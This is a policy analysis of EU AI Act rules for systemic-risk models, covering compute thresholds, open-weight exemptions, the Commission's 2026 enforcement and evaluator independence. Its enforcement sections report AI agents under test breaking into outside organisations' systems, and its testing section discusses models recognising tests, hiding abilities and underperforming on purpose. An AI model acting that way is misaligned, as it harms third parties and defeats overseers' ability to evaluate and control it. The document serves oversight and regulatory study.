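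Hooker was therefore right that a model below the threshold can be dangerous, and the problem has grown since she wrote. This doesn't mean the EU should drop the threshold, because the Act also allows a model to be classified by its capabilities. But classifying a model below the threshold this way requires someone to test it without being prompted by a compute figure.

### ESM3 and the limits of "general-purpose"

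The protein-design model ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, has become a test case for designation below the threshold. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the Commission should designate it even though its training used only about 10^24 FLOP. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective and experimentally untested. Other researchers they cite doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real danger.

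Only a general-purpose model can belong to the systemic-risk class, and the Commission's criterion for generality relies on human language. ESM3 works with protein sequences, structures and functions, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines leave it outside the Act. They want the Commission to count a wide range of tasks within biology as generality, and point out that the designation criteria in Annex XIII mention biological sequences. The guidelines leave more room for this than Qureshi and colleagues suggest, because a model that misses the usual criterion can still count as general-purpose if it "exceptionally" displays significant generality.

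The compute figure is a weaker part of Qureshi and colleagues' case. They attribute it to the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is the one anyone can download. But by their own numbers, training that version on one pass through the 771 billion tokens would take about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below even the 10^23 criterion. The figure they cite fits the 98-billion-parameter version, which users can reach only through the company's filtered service. The downloadable version, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, is therefore also the hardest to call general-purpose. Its free licence covers only academic and research use, so it would not qualify for the open-source exemption either.

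### How many providers the threshold catches

The nine chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code's safety chapter feared that the threshold would soon catch too many models, whereas ESM3's critics worry about the models it misses. In a July 2025 statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the nine said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

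Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the Act's compute threshold by the end of 2028. They also considered a moving threshold that would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. This would add only 14 to 16 models a year and would better suit the Act's relative definition.

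The chairs proposed four remedies:

- raise the threshold;
- give providers a quick and reliable way to contest their classification;
- explore thresholds based on capabilities or other factors besides compute;
- announce that enforcement will concentrate on risks specific to the most capable models.

A new threshold of 10^26 FLOP had been publicly suggested, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed to be a systemic-risk model at that threshold.

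Under the guidelines, a provider can contest its model's classification by submitting benchmark results or forecasts to show that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission sets itself no deadline for a decision, and the provider must carry out its duties while it waits. The provider cannot succeed by citing its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk rather than proof that there is none.

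To help the Commission look beyond compute, experts convened by its Joint Research Centre wrote six reports on how to categorise models, which the Commission announced in October 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the Commission's consolidated text of the Act. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the 2026 amendments dealt with problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold or published the required list of systemic-risk models, which may omit trade secrets.

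Without a list, it is hard to tell how far the chairs' assumption has held. More than 30 providers received the Commission's first information requests in August 2026, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), but receiving one does not prove that a provider has a systemic-risk model.

### Should the largest open models be exempt?

Open-source developers raised the burden on small projects during the 2023 negotiations. They also point to benefits of open release that heavy duties could destroy. Outside researchers can examine a model's weights without the company's permission, and smaller companies can build on a free model without depending on a few large suppliers.

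The argument about burdens is strong for volunteer projects, but few of them can pay for a training run above 10^25 FLOP, and a company that can pay for one can usually afford tests. Heim and Koessler expect cheaper chips and better algorithms to bring less wealthy developers above any fixed threshold, so this may change. The argument about scrutiny supports publishing weights, but it does not justify letting developers skip testing first.

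The argument for withholding the exemption is that nobody can recall published weights and users can cheaply remove the safeguards. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that open models should be judged by how much danger they add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They found too little evidence to assess this added danger for most kinds of misuse. That was a fair objection to banning open release, but it is less persuasive against a duty to test, since providers would use testing to assess the added danger.

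How much an open model adds depends partly on how far it trails the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI (October 2026) estimated a longer lag for cybersecurity.

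Gaps this short support the argument that open models increase competition, because free models are now close substitutes for the best paid ones. They also strengthen the case for testing, because if a closed model becomes dangerously good at hacking, people may be able to download a model with similar ability about half a year later, without the filters and account checks. The AI Office could use the closed models' test results as an early warning, and software companies could use those months to fix weaknesses. On this evidence, the legislators were right to withdraw the exemption from the most capable models.

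The rules are less successful in defining which models they cover. A model trained just below 10^25 FLOP and three months behind the leaders might not "match" the most advanced models, and the guidelines do not specify how close it must come. Its provider could then claim the full open-source exemption and skip the Article 55 tests. Llama 3.1 405B, however, remains above the threshold although newer models have long overtaken it.

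This gap in the rules matters most for Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models. The Act applies to them once they offer a model in the EU, which includes uploading it to a public repository for download there. A Chinese provider whose model is above the threshold must run the same tests as an American one and appoint an EU representative. The Commission expects providers that have not signed the Code, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. These providers may also receive more requests for information and model access. Huxiu's analysis recommends that Chinese companies build compliance into training and testing early and treat it as a competitive strength.

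A provider could instead clearly bar people from distributing or using its model in the EU. If a European company built the model into a product anyway, the Commission would treat that company as the model's provider. If it were a systemic-risk model, the company would have to test it despite having had no part in training it.

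## First enforcement of the evaluation duties, July to December 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations, as Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

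### The Commission's powers

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information, including the provider's test results | It needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risks |
| 93 | Request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | To request risk reduction, its own evaluation must have raised a serious and substantiated concern |
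| 101 | Fine a provider | The provider broke the rules, gave misleading information, refused access or ignored a requested measure, intentionally or negligently |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million.

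*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission will use these powers. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights and source code, the machines that host it, and its internal state while it runs. This access can match or exceed what the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record the tests, which would make it harder for the provider to learn the questions and train its model on them. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

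The Commission can download an open-weight model and start testing it without asking anyone. It would need the provider's help only for unpublished material, such as training records or internal versions. But a recall would not remove copies that others have already downloaded.

The Commission can request information and test models before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures before then, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points to an infringement. Opening proceedings does not mean that the Commission has found an infringement. Before it can impose a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

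### From information requests to planned investigations

Before August, the EU depended on whatever access companies chose to offer. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, pointed out that from August companies would have to answer information requests and, where necessary, give access to their models.

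The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI models, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and says the Office assumed in its requests that companies had used the first year to prepare. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The Office also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. The people who wrote the Code's safety chapter had requested the whistleblower tool a year earlier.

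Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises an interview with Virkkunen, distinguishes two sets of requests. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A selected group of leading developers, which the Commission did not name, received questions about safety and security:

- how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models;
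- what access they give external evaluators;
- how they act on those evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The two questions about evaluators concern the part of the Code that providers resisted most during drafting. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some.

On 9 October the Act's 60-member scientific panel held a special meeting. According to the European Commission, it discussed loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring, and self-improving AI systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen told the panel the requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

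Five days later, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the escaped agents. According to Constantin, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

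### Does the Act cover a model before release?

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to the incidents, because they happened while the companies were testing the models. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models at this stage. On this reading, Article 55 does not apply until release, however dangerous the model is.

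Another argument for the exemption is practical. Tests of hacking ability need to be realistic to be useful, and a company might choose easier ones if it risked a fine whenever a test went wrong. This is a good reason to be lenient about honest mistakes but a weaker one to exempt testing altogether, since a company can run a demanding test in a well-secured environment.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Article 55(1)(b) of the Act gives this view some support, since it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything from the main training run onwards as work on the same model, so an agent that escapes during testing may be an early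 version of a later product.

The Code supports the same reading because it calls for risk assessment throughout a model's lifecycle, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's signatures mainly show that they accepted assessment during development as reasonable practice.

Models that a company never intends to release are a harder case. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš 2026) argues that the Act may cover these too. In its report on its incident, OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Recital 97 of the Act exempts models used purely for internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that does much of the work of building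 the next commercial model might fail the first condition, and one that breaks into someone else's systems might fail the second.

The recital adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". However, it also repeats the exclusion for pre-release research, and recitals can only guide how courts read the articles.

Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". An agent's attacks on real organisations over the internet probably fall outside that term, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and the companies did not intend their agents to break into these organisations.

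The Commission's best case therefore rests on what the companies failed to do. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell some of the most advanced models in the EU, and the Commission can ask whether they properly assessed the risks of developing them. The case is much weaker for a research model with no connection to any product. According to Stanciuc, the Commission has also asked whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU, which could matter because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level".

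Only the Court of Justice can settle whether the exemption covers everything before release, and the answer matters most for open-weight models. If everything before release is exempt, the Commission could not enforce the Code's development-stage tests until the weights became available. It would also struggle to use interim measures to stop a first release, because these require evidence of an infringement. By the time an infringement was possible, people could already have copied the weights.

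### Who may test, and with what access

The Code requires most signatories to use independent external evaluators but lets them choose the evaluators. The AI Office has therefore begun to define who is suitable. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited specialists to a workshop if they had a record of high-quality testing or influential work on evaluation policy. The Commission selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended online on 15 July.

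At the workshop, the AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which the European Commission published on 21 October, describes the main criteria. Evaluators should know the field in which the harm could occur, have the skills to test for it and be free of the provider's influence.

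Participants generally welcomed the proposal but raised some concerns. They asked the Office to clarify the scoring system and suggested how to score financial and management independence. Financial independence is especially hard to judge because providers usually pay for the tests and a small evaluator may depend on a few large clients. The Office responded during the workshop and in the October report, and said its views could change as the field develops.

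The proposed scores apply to evaluators that providers hire. Separate rules apply to experts whom the Commission appoints. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, proposes conditions for outsiders who work inside AI companies.

| Evaluator | Test of independence |
|---|---|
| Hired by the provider under the Code | No financial, operational or management dependence on the provider; the AI Office proposes to score this |
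| Appointed by the Commission | The Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, past appointments, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months |
| Embedded in a company, as the Forum proposes | No ownership or control by AI companies, no other significant business with them, no payment that depends on the findings, and full editorial control |

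The Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel without an open call. Most members are academics, but the panel also includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, a group that has tested models for OpenAI. The rules do not automatically exclude experts with such ties. A strict exclusion would avoid conflicts of interest, but it would rule out some of the people with the most experience testing advanced models.

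On 27 November the AI Office invited proposals on embedded evaluation, in which independent outsiders get employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 asks whether this access should include models used only inside the company, training data, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. It also asks what evaluators may publish, when a company may delay or redact their reports, and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators.

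Embedded evaluators could examine models that ordinary pre-release tests never cover, such as the one in OpenAI's incident. They could also check how a company supervises its own tests. The main danger is that evaluators who spend months alongside a company's staff may come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. In its call, the AI Office mentions rotation and cooling-off periods as possible safeguards.

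According to the Forum's letter, leading AI companies have themselves called for embedded evaluators. Publication will probably be harder to negotiate. The Forum wants evaluators to be open about their methods, their findings and the access they received, but companies have trade secrets to protect. Neither the Act nor the Code explicitly requires embedded evaluation, but both require testing to reflect the state of the art. If the AI Office comes to regard embedding as part of that standard, providers that don't use embedded evaluators may have to explain why.

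### How much a test result can prove

Better evaluators will not help much if models behave differently when tested. If a new model misbehaves less often in tests than its predecessor did, evaluators cannot tell from that rate alone whether the model has become safer or better at recognising tests.

Evaluators can look for clues in the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This helps only if the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. If a model could solve hard problems without writing out its steps, evaluators would have little to read.

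These possibilities weaken reassuring results more than alarming ones. A model that designs a working cyberattack during a test has shown that it can, but if it fails, evaluators have to consider whether it lacked the ability, hid it or needed better tools. Current tests are therefore better suited to justifying restrictions on a model than to clearing it for release. This is a serious problem for open weights because the provider cannot undo a mistaken release.

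The rules address part of the problem. The Code requires providers to look for deliberate underperformance and to add a safety margin to their risk tiers. Providers have good reason to make that margin wide, since a model may have hidden an ability. The Commission's right to inspect and modify a model's internal state could also help its evaluators find signs that the model has recognised a test.

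Regulators also need to compare results from different companies. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and its partner institutes abroad were still working on how to make evaluations comparable, including how models are run and how their answers are scored. Two providers can therefore report different scores for models of similar ability. Common methods would help, but in February several AI Office officials argued in the journal *Science* that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without placing excessive burdens on developers, according to MLex's *AI evaluations should avoid excessive burdens, EU officials say in joint article* (2026).

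### Pace and staffing

Shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Their letter, reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), argued that the system's credibility depended on penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the first of the summer's break-ins with "silence".

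A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Commission also faced pressure from Washington. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

The Commission has moved faster than its critics feared. It sent its first requests within about three weeks, and formal investigations in December or January would fall within Touzet's six months. But it has not gone as far as the critics wanted, since its reported steps so far rely on what companies disclose about themselves. To verify those disclosures, the AI Office would have to examine records of training compute, rerun evaluations and compare the results with the companies' own.

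That work requires specialists, and the Office has few. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures, with 38 of 145 staff in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Touzet concluded that the Office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models, and act on biological and loss-of-control risks without waiting for a visible disaster.

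This is sensible advice for a small regulator, but it could leave the developers of somewhat weaker open-weight models with little scrutiny. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget, so existing staff would have to start any investigation that opens in December.
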